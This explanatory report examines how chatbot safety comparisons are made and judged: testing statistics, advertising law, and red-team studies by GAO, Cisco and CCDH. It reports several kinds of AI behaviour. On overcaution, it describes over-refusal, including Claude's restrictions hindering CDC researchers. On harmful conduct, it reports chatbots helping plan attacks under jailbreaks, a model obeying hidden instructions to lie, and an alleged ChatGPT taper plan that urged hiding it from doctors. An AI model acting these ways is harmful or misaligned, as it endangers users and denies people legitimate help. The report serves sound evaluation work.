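"Safer" could refer to any harm, from bomb plans to bad advice for a suicidal teenager, and a chatbot may be better on one and worse on another. The developer has to name the harm and use prompts that test for it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts concerned political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Answering one of these would clearly have broken the policy, answering seven would have been borderline, and answering two would clearly have been fine. On such a test, a chatbot that answers an innocent question gets a worse safety score than one that refuses.

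The number of attempts matters just as much. One of the studies they criticise compared two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request and graded the most promising one for the first method, but graded only a single response for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will almost always work at least once in 392 tries. A company could make a rival look dangerous in the same way, by trying each prompt once on its own product and hundreds of times on the rival's.

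The effect of a chatbot's settings on its measured safety depends on how many responses testers take per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 at settings that made its choice of tokens more or less random. When they took one response per prompt, about 20% of attacks succeeded at nearly every setting. When they took 49 responses and counted a prompt as a failure if any of them was harmful, the more random settings looked much worse. A safety claim is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the settings and the number of attempts.

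The grader can create a difference where none exists. Let α be a chatbot's true failure rate on the test. The rate that the grader reports will be, on average:

(share of real failures it catches) × α + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and an automatic grader is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses. A similar problem occurred with a real model, Claude 2.1, which had its own way of responding safely. Two automatic graders often marked these responses as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

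A developer can correct for the grader's errors if people check a sample of its decisions for each product. It subtracts the grader's false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by the difference between the grader's detection rate and false-alarm rate. The corrected rate is 50% for both systems, since (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 both equal 0.50. Few jailbreak studies report a grader's accuracy separately for each model, so readers usually can't make this correction.

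Finally, the developer must state which versions it compared and when. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that made Fable 5 hand biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. The model's name stayed the same, so a comparison of over-refusal made in July would have been out of date by mid-August. New versions can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often obeys hidden instructions to lie.

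A complete claim, which a competitor could check, might read: "In October 2026, with default settings and one attempt per prompt, our model gave harmful help on 1% of 4,000 cybersecurity prompts and theirs on 2%, according to experts who didn't know which model wrote each response."

### How large a sample it takes

Suppose testers send chatbots A and B 1,000 prompts each, drawn at random from the same population. A fails 10 times and B fails 20 times. B's failure rate is twice as high, which sounds decisive, but the difference is only 1.0 percentage point and chance affects both counts. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is:

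(p_B − p_A) ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

Here p_A and p_B are the observed failure rates and n is the number of prompts each chatbot received. With these numbers, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. Because it includes zero, the two chatbots could be equally safe, or A could be slightly worse. The test makes it more likely that A is safer but doesn't establish it.

If the rates stay the same over 4,000 prompts per chatbot, the interval shrinks to between about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which establishes the difference for prompts of that kind. Quadrupling the number of prompts only halves the interval's width, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

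Testers can detect a difference in safety with fewer prompts if they give both chatbots the same ones, because then neither can happen to get a harder set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared prompts, both chatbots fail on 8, only A fails on 2, and only B fails on 12. The 8 prompts that both fail don't help show which chatbot is safer. If the chatbots were equally safe, each of the 14 prompts on which only one fails would be like a coin toss, and 14 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time.

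| Test | A's failures | B's failures | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate prompts each | 10 | 20 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 4,000 separate prompts each | 40 | 80 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| The same 1,000 prompts, 8 shared failures | 10 | 20 | 0.3 to 1.7 |

Testing both chatbots on the same prompts narrows the confidence interval for the difference in their failure rates only to the extent that they tend to fail on the same ones. If their failures coincided no more often than chance would predict, the interval would be about as wide as with separate sets of prompts.

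Rarer failures need larger tests. If two chatbots fail on 0.1% and 0.2% of prompts, each needs about 11,500 separate prompts before the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, ten times as many as for rates of 1% and 2%. Even if a chatbot had no failures in 1,000 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is above both 0.1% and 0.2%.

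A developer can also get a favourable result by chance if it runs many comparisons. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe and one company compares them on 20 different harms. At the 95% confidence level, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the company's product. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. Even if the company reports that result accurately, readers also need to know about the other 19 comparisons.

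### How the order can reverse

Even with unlimited testing, there may be no single answer to which of two chatbots is safer. Suppose chatbot A fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of hostile ones, while chatbot B fails on 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 4% of hostile ones. Which one fails less often overall depends on the share of prompts that are hostile.

| Hostile share of prompts | A's overall failure rate | B's overall failure rate | Safer chatbot |
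|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.34% | A |
| 3.2% | 0.42% | 0.42% | Neither |
| 10% | 1.09% | 0.67% | B |

To find where the order flips, let h be the hostile share, with all rates in per cent:

0.1(1 − h) + 10h = 0.3(1 − h) + 4h

The solution is h = 0.2/6.2, or about 3.2%. Each company could therefore use accurate figures to advertise its chatbot as the safer one, if it chose a mix of prompts that suited it. A hospital whose staff use a chatbot under their own names would probably do better with A, while a company that offers a chatbot to anonymous strangers might do better with B.

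Publishing the two rates separately would let customers apply their own mix. That mix may still change, because attackers can choose their target. If they learn that A is easier to break, more of them will attack A, and its overall failure rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

### Better scores without a safer product

A developer can lower its chatbot's rate of harmful answers by making it refuse more. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Shortly after launch, the question "What is protein?" made Fable switch to the weaker Opus 4.8, although the same question later got a normal response. A filter that blocks that question will also block many dangerous ones, but some of the reduction in harmful answers comes from strictness rather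 than from accurately separating dangerous questions from harmless ones.

For a fair comparison, testers could adjust both chatbots until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 1%, and then count the harmful answers each gives. Outsiders usually can't adjust a company's filters, so the practical alternative is to publish how often each chatbot gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. If one chatbot does better on both measures, over-refusal doesn't explain its lead. If one gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless requests, customers will have to decide how much refusal they can tolerate.

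Tests that use published jailbreaks can also be misleading, because a developer can train its model to refuse them all while a new one still works. Keeping the prompts secret prevents this but makes the result hard for anyone else to check. A comparison can also be unfair if the attacks were developed against only one of the products. If researchers spend a month searching for prompts that beat A and then try the same prompts on B, B will probably look better even if it's equally weak. A fairer test gives equally skilled attackers the same time with each product and lets them adapt their attacks.

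Counting all failures equally can also make the less safe product look safer. Suppose A fails 30 times and B fails 12 times on the same test, but only one of A's failures is grave, compared with four of B's, and the rest are trivial. If a grave failure is w times as bad as a trivial one, A's total harm is 29 + w and B's is 8 + 4w, so A is safer whenever w is more than 7. If each level of Anthropic's draft severity scale is three times as serious as the one below, a grave failure two levels above a trivial one would count nine times as much, which would make A safer.

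A more capable model can do more damage each time it fails. If a new model gives harmful help half as often as the old one, but its help is five times as damaging, it does two and a half times as much harm on the same requests. In its June statement, Anthropic called Fable's safeguards substantially more effective than any before, but described the resulting risk only as "comparable" to that of existing models. By that account, Fable needed much better safeguards to keep the risk about the same. Someone who read only the sentence about the safeguards might think Fable was safer than its rivals, which Anthropic didn't claim.

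### The evidence behind three claims

Anthropic's claim about Fable's safeguards covers every model any company had previously deployed, so it needs evidence about rivals. Most of the public evidence was in the launch post and system card that Anthropic published on 9 June.

| Test of Fable 5's safeguards | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| External bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No other model | No universal jailbreak |
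| Red-teaming by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | No other model | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |
| Internal test, shown as a graph | Anthropic's earlier public models | Fable resisted jailbreaks better |
| Test by an unnamed outside partner | Other models, including Opus 4.8 and 4.7 | Fable was the most robust and answered no harmful single requests |
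| Automated attempts to elicit misuse, about 440 per model | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 | Fable was less susceptible overall, and over half of its transcripts involved a switch to Opus |

This is good evidence that Fable was harder to misuse for cyberattacks than Anthropic's earlier models, but much weaker evidence that it was harder to misuse than OpenAI's or Google's. Only the partner's test might have included those companies' models, and the launch post names just two models from that test, both Anthropic's. It also doesn't give the number of prompts.

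That test also used 30 public jailbreak techniques, which are the easiest to prepare for. None of them got a harmful answer to any request, whereas AISI's own red-teamers got such answers within hours. AISI stressed that its results were interim and that the time its testers took was "not a measure of the relative robustness" of Fable's safeguards. It added that the results were not directly comparable with those from its tests of other models. Three days later, Anthropic nevertheless included AISI's work among the tests that it said had shown Fable's safeguards to be substantially more effective.

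Anthropic may have had better comparisons that it didn't publish. When it announced Fable's return on 30 June, it used a narrower description, "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model". This compares Fable only with the company's own products, and the public evidence supports it fairly well.

Anthropic also claims in its system card that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Anthropic had designed its main behavioural tests for Claude models, so for this comparison it used Petri, an open-source testing package that it created and the non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains. Petri runs a smaller, public set of scenarios in which software simulates both the users and the tools. Every developer's model can face the same scenarios and outsiders can repeat the test, which makes Petri a sounder basis for comparison than the separately published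 figures that the card generally uses for rival models. But because the scenarios are public, any developer can train on them. The sentence in the card's summary also omits details readers need, such as which rival models Anthropic tested and which kinds of behaviour it measured.

Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, made the third claim in a legal deposition released in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety*, he said that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" and contrasted this with lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. He was comparing an absence of known cases with a set of allegations. He didn't say how many people use each product or how many of them are at risk, so his comparison doesn't give a rate for either product.

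A record of no linked deaths may mean very little for the less popular of two chatbots. Suppose two chatbots are equally dangerous, but one has 50 times as many users. If people had linked 20 deaths to the larger one, the expected number for the smaller would be 0.4, and there would be about a two-in-three chance of none. Nobody could be sure the record was complete either, since families don't always know that a relative was talking to a chatbot.

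Musk's comparison also leaves out other harms. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok had posted racist messages, created nonconsensual images of adults and generated explicit images of children. OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that regulators are scrutinizing both Grok and ChatGPT.

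Someone who claims a rival's product is more dangerous should at least know what the rival has published about it. At the trial in April, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk what he knew about the company's safety measures. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe, though he later acknowledged that his own AI company seeks profit too. When asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he asked why it would be a card.

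### What advertising law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main regulator of advertising in the United States. Under a policy statement it attached to a 1984 case, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, explicit or implied, before making it. To decide how much evidence is reasonable, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it's true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider enough.

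Claims about a product's safety face a stricter test. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. A company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the evidence it advertises, and exaggerating the amount or type of evidence is deceptive. State consumer protection laws also apply, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

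A developer may say that its chatbot is imperfect but safer than a competitor's, as long as it has evidence for the comparison.

The FTC treats vague boasts more leniently. In a letter explaining its approach to deception, the FTC (1983) told Congress that it generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, which lawyers call puffery. "The friendliest chatbot on Earth" would probably qualify. "Best-aligned in the world", a phrase from the Filipino edition of OpenAI's launch page for Astra, is harder to classify. It sounds like a boast, but OpenAI also publishes alignment test results, so a customer might reasonably think the company had measured alignment against competitors and scored highest.

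Anthropic's sentence about Fable is much further from puffery. In it, Anthropic describes a measurable property, compares it with that of every earlier model and says that tests showed the result. To make that claim in an advertisement, Anthropic would need tests that support a comparison with the whole industry. It isn't clear that the FTC would treat the sentence as advertising, since Anthropic wrote it in a dispute with the government, although it posted the statement where customers would read it. The launch post plainly promotes a product, but its claim about the partner's test is narrower. Musk's remark isn't advertising because he made it under questioning in a lawsuit, but the same words would be advertising on Grok's home page.

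The law requires companies to have evidence for their claims but doesn't require them to publish it. The FTC asks individual companies for their evidence privately, so a claim can be lawful even if no customer can check it. A claim that turns out to be true was still unlawful if the company had no good reason to believe it when making it. Later evidence may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it doesn't undo the violation.

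For chatbots, the hardest requirement may be that the profession generally accepts the method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often don't clearly define a successful attack and that many use the term differently. If experts don't agree on how to compare two chatbots' resistance to jailbreaks, a company that advertises such a comparison may struggle to show that its method meets this requirement, even if it tested carefully.

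## What have published comparisons of chatbots found?

Testers have gotten harmful answers from every leading chatbot they have compared, but their comparisons don't all rank the chatbots in the same order. Anthropic's Claude ranks at or near the top of most of them. However, two OpenAI models resisted jailbreaks better in one test, and an Amazon model had the lowest failure rate in part of another. Most of the results are for models whose developers have since released newer versions.

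### The US government's covert test

The newest comparison is GAO's covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, released on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the publicly funded test. According to MeriTalk, GAO chose the four chatbots using survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

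All four chatbots eventually gave usable help. GAO graded the plans by hand, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is more careful than using an automated judge. It found the plans largely viable, with some mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* adds that one map put roads in the wrong place and that one plan overlooked high walls around a target. GAO judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would have succeeded.

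GAO's testers succeeded with all four chatbots in one attempt each, which is fairly strong evidence about the group. If every chatbot had the same chance p of giving in to testers like GAO's, all four would give in with probability p⁴. That is below 5% whenever p is below about 47%, so the shared chance is probably higher than 47%. By the same reasoning, one success in one attempt shows only that p is probably above 5% for any one chatbot. GAO didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't rank the four.

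OpenAI's response shows how much a failure rate depends on what the tester counts. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and, according to FedScoop, said that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, ChatGPT failed on less than 1% of responses. GAO counted whole attempts to obtain a plan, and ChatGPT failed on the only one. GAO's count matters more to an attacker who needs only a few bad answers.

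OpenAI also sent the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, its newer model, and reported that Astra refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The test was also easier than the original, because GAO's staff had adapted their requests to the older model's replies, while someone attacking Astra would adapt them to Astra's.

The other companies questioned how far the result can be generalised. SpaceXAI said it moderates different kinds of account differently and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower risk. A free or foreign account might therefore have met stricter safeguards, although an attacker can also pay for an account. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting why they want it, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. GAO agreed with Anthropic that a comparison with ordinary internet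 searches would be useful, but said measuring any time saved by using a chatbot was outside the scope of its investigation.

The test also gives a little evidence about account monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### Cisco's tests of single prompts and conversations

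In May 2026, Cisco published a much larger comparison, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI (then often called xAI). The test used 30,090 single prompts, plus 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. In the conversations, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or escalating gradually.

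The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models, using figures from Cisco, SC Media and SiliconANGLE (2026). Lower is safer.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
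| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |

The two kinds of test rank the models differently, as Conley and Chang emphasise, but most of the change in this table comes from Amazon's models. Without them, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 change places. Their rates on single prompts are so close that chance could explain the difference, assuming that each model received an equal share of the prompts, or about 2,000.

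Attacks on Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than in single-turn tests. This is puzzling, because an attacker who can keep talking after a refusal should do at least as well as one who must stop. The two tests must therefore differ in more than length, perhaps in the prompts themselves or in what counts as one attack. For the same reason, the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 can't be attributed to extra turns alone.

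Nova 2 Lite's first place in conversations is uncertain too. If the prompts were split equally, each model received about 466 conversational prompts, and the 95% interval for the difference between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about −0.5 to 7.0 percentage points, so the two could be equally resistant. The real uncertainty is larger because prompts from the same conversation aren't independent. The gap between either model and Grok is far too large for chance to explain.

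Cisco wants developers to review a model by hand before release if its failure rates on single prompts and in conversations differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that limit. The rule helps spot models whose good scores on single prompts are misleading, but it is a poor test of safety. It would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest failure rate in conversations, and pass a model that failed 80% of the time on both tests. Cisco's other proposal, that developers publish separate rates for each type of attack, is more useful. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the most and least vulnerable models often differed widely on the same type of attack.

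The test also covered a mix of harms, including hate speech, specialised advice and more dangerous requests, and a single success rate counts them all equally. Cisco tested the models without the extra filters and account monitoring that many commercial products have, so the figures are more useful to a company building on a bare model than to someone using a finished chatbot.

Cisco paid for the study and has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Cisco argues that if no model is safe under repeated attack, customers need protection outside the model, which it sells as AI Defense. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced in November that the product would also use a model from one of the companies in the study. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and most developers already follow the advice to add safeguards outside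 the model. But it would help if a tester with nothing to sell repeated the measurements.

In July the Wall Street Journal reported more alarming results from tests by Cisco. According to Digital Trends' summary, researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough. This supports the developers' claim that perfect safety is unattainable, but it doesn't show which of the three chatbots was hardest to get past.

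Some coverage made the July result look more precise than it was. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gave a success rate of 88% in its headline. That figure appears to be the May result for Grok, which covered the whole mixture of harms, not just biological weapons. Grok wasn't among the three chatbots that the July reports named.

### Chatbots and planned violence

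GAO and Cisco tried hard to get past safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harms, tested something closer to ordinary use. In late 2025, its researchers and journalists from CNN posed as teenagers planning school shootings, bombings and assassinations. They sent ten chatbots messages that suggested these plans, then asked about targets and weapons. CCDH published the results in March 2026.

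Eight of the ten chatbots usually helped. Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97% of them. Claude refused about two-thirds of the time, and Snapchat's My AI refused slightly more than half the time. CCDH also recorded whether each chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence, and found that only Claude did so reliably. This is useful because a refusal alone may do little for a teenager who is seriously considering an attack.

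CCDH collected more than 700 responses, enough to distinguish Claude from Meta AI but not to rank chatbots with similar scores. It also counted publicly available information, such as maps and addresses, as help. Most people who ask for a map of a school mean no harm, so whether these answers are failures depends on how clearly the earlier messages revealed the user's intentions. CCDH also has an interest in alarming results because it campaigns for stricter regulation, and developers have an interest in reassuring ones.

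### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company paid for its own work and relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

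OpenAI found that the two Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned overall than Claude Opus 4 in its simulations. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons.

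A result that goes against the tester's own product deserves extra weight, because testers are usually suspected of favoring their own products. The exercise still had an unavoidable weakness, because each company had developed its tests while working on its own models. A test might therefore be unusually hard or easy for a model it wasn't designed for.

In the cross-tests, OpenAI also asked factual questions to see how often models make things up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered many more and got more wrong. Claude would therefore rank higher if only wrong answers were counted, though o3 might well rank higher if only useful answers were.

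The nearest equivalent since the 2025 tests is Anthropic's use of Petri, the public testing package, to compare its newer models with rivals'. But Anthropic runs that comparison alone, whereas in 2025 a competitor also chose tests for each company's models.

### How AILuminate gives grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by how often they fail. MLCommons sends each one 12,000 prompts that developers haven't seen, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime and bad specialist advice. Several grading models then flag responses that break the rules.

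Most grades depend on how a system's rate of rule-breaking responses compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons built from small, openly available models. The last column of the table shows what the cut-offs would mean if the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its responses.

| Grade | Cut-off | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses break the rules | Under 0.1% |
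| Very good | Under half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Over 6% |

A relative scale makes sense when nobody knows what failure rate is acceptable, because it at least shows whether a product is better or worse than something available today. But it can mislead, because two products can both be rated "good" even if one fails three times as often as the other. Also, if MLCommons replaced the reference system with one that failed 1% of the time, a product that failed 1.8% of the time would fall from "good" to "fair" without having changed.

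Only the "Excellent" grade has a fixed limit, which works out to fewer than 12 failures in 12,000 responses, so the test is large enough to measure the overall rate reasonably well. It is less reliable for a single hazard. If the prompts were spread evenly, each hazard would have 1,000, and by the rule of three, even a perfect result on one hazard would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

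MLCommons published its first grades in December 2024, and no system got "excellent". Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small models from Google and Microsoft got "very good". GPT-4o and the largest version of Meta's Llama got "good". OLMo, a research model not designed with safety in mind, got "poor". These grades are now mainly of historical interest because all the major developers have since released several generations of models.

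Cisco objects that AILuminate relies on single prompts, a criticism that applies to the grades above. Anthropic has criticized single-prompt tests in general for similar reasons. To study the related problem of hostile prompts, MLCommons published an early version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025, in which the safety scores of 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average under attack. A good AILuminate grade is therefore much stronger evidence of how a model handles users who ask for something harmful directly than of how it handles users who know how to disguise the request.

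### Grading companies instead of answers

The AI Safety Index ranks companies rather than chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful AI, collects evidence about each company and asks outside experts to grade the company. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including how a company assesses risks, what it publishes, how it governs itself, and whether it has a plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

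Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company scored higher than a D on plans for controlling future AI.

One of the index's six areas covers current harms and draws partly on benchmark results, so the index overlaps somewhat with tests of responses. But most of it concerns things that a user can't observe in a chat. A company could raise its score by publishing a better safety policy or protecting whistleblowers, without changing any of its chatbot's answers. These practices matter because a company that looks for problems is more likely to find them. They might be a better guide than a test score to how the company's next model will behave, but they can't show which chatbot is currently less likely to give a teenager dangerous advice.

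The experts also have to rely on what companies disclose, so a company may get a low mark because it keeps good procedures secret, or a high mark for impressive documents that it doesn't follow closely.

### Do the same products come out ahead?

Claude was in the top group in CCDH's test and in AILuminate's first grades. In Cisco's study, it was in the top group on single prompts and close to the top in conversations. Anthropic also shared the top grade in the AI Safety Index. The testers had different methods and interests, so these results probably aren't a coincidence. The clearest exception is OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test, where o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude.

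Some of Claude's lead may come from refusing more requests overall. GAO, Cisco and CCDH measured how the chatbots answered harmful requests, not how often they refused harmless ones. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal's July report also said that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, though one case can't show how often this happens.

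The Grok and Gemini models did badly in Cisco's test conversations, but this doesn't show that either product line is the least safe, because Cisco didn't test Perplexity or Meta AI, which had the worst results in CCDH's tests. The tests overlap too little to support a single ranking.

It is also hard to say why the rankings change between tests, because the tests usually differ in several ways at once. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than Claude in a 2025 test, but Claude did better than GPT-5.4 in Cisco's conversations in 2026. New model versions, different attacks or different graders could explain the change. Running the 2025 test on the 2026 models would help to separate these explanations, but nobody has done so.

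The effect of a setting is clearer, because neither a new version nor another kind of harm can explain it. Switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of attacks in conversations, enough to move Grok from behind Gemini 3 Pro to well ahead of it. A ranking that lists only "Grok" is therefore too vague. According to Help Net Security, reasoning is off by default in this model, and no public benchmark or model card that Cisco's researchers reviewed shows this kind of variation.

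More turns probably help attackers against most models, although Cisco's study can't isolate the effect. An earlier Cisco study of eight models that anyone can download found that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as on single prompts. The success rate in conversations reached 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. But the number of turns alone doesn't explain which model ranks first, since the top of the table changes mainly because of Amazon's unexplained results.

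Results could also depend heavily on the type of harm and the kind of user. CCDH's supposed teenagers showed signs of violent intentions, while Cisco's attackers adapted their requests to get around refusals. A chatbot that is good at noticing a troubled user may do well in the first test and badly in the second. GAO tested two harms but only one on each chatbot, so its test can't show whether bombing plans were easier to obtain than plans to attack the grid.

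The dispute between GAO and OpenAI shows that graders can score the same exchange as either a failure or nearly perfect. In the automated tests, a grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, as Chouldechova and colleagues warn. That difference could easily reorder models with similar scores, such as the two versions of Claude Opus, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between Claude and Grok.

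### Tests of models that have moved on

GAO's results came out at least five months after the tests. By then OpenAI had released its GPT-6 models, and Anthropic had released Fable 5. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* said GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and the company had made considerable improvements since. Google also said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI and Anthropic described stronger protections.

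The companies have a point, because none of the comparisons by GAO, Cisco or CCDH included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The results are still relevant because older versions can stay in use, especially inside other companies' products. But someone choosing between the newest chatbots has little independent evidence that covers all of them. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more recent and includes Fable 5, though it used a basic set of publicly known attacks.

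A newer version isn't always safer. In Cisco's study, attacks succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5, both on single prompts and in conversations. Chance might explain the small difference in conversations, but it probably doesn't explain the difference on single prompts. A developer that responds to a bad result by pointing to a newer model therefore needs to show that the new model does better on the same kind of test. OpenAI at least tried to do this with Astra, although it evaluated the results itself.

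Testers could shorten the delay by repeating an automated comparison whenever a developer releases a model. Cisco's method would make this easier than GAO's, which required site visits and expert interviews. However, testers can't use Cisco's method to find out whether a plan would have worked.

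## Does the impossibility of perfect safety excuse a harmful failure?

The impossibility of perfect safety excuses a harmful failure only if the developer couldn't reasonably have prevented that particular failure. This depends on what the developer knew, what it could have changed and what other users would have lost from the change. American courts are now taking up these questions in lawsuits over deaths that families link to chatbots.

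### Every failure and this failure

A developer may be right that some harmful answers will always get through and still be at fault for one of them, just as fans will blame a goalkeeper who lets a slow ball roll between his feet even though no goalkeeper saves every shot.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her seizure medication. Her parents allege that the chatbot, then running GPT-4o, wrote a day-by-day schedule that reduced her dose to zero in about 25 days, and that it at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She died in February, about two days after her last dose. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model is no longer available. No court has ruled on the allegations.

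Testers could find a request like hers without searching all 10²⁴ plausible prompts of 80 characters. Pharmacists already know which drugs are dangerous to stop without supervision. Writing ten ways of asking how to come off each of 300 common drugs would produce 3,000 prompts, fewer than Common Sense Media tried on ChatGPT for Teens.

The conversation also gave the safeguards many more opportunities to work. The New York Times found that Wan expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. If a safeguard had only a 5% chance of reacting to each of those messages, and the reactions were independent, it would have reacted at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁸, or 99.97%. In practice they aren't independent, because a model that misreads a situation once tends to keep misreading it, and a single warning might not have saved her. But bad luck is a poor explanation for a failure with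 so many opportunities to prevent it.

Her parents also point to OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users can't override the rulebook's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The difference is good evidence that OpenAI could have given the medical guidance higher priority. It doesn't show that the model would always have followed it, since firm rules can fail too. OpenAI could reply that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that most of them would lose something if it banned medical advice. But a rule against writing schedules for stopping seizure drugs would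 affect very few of them.

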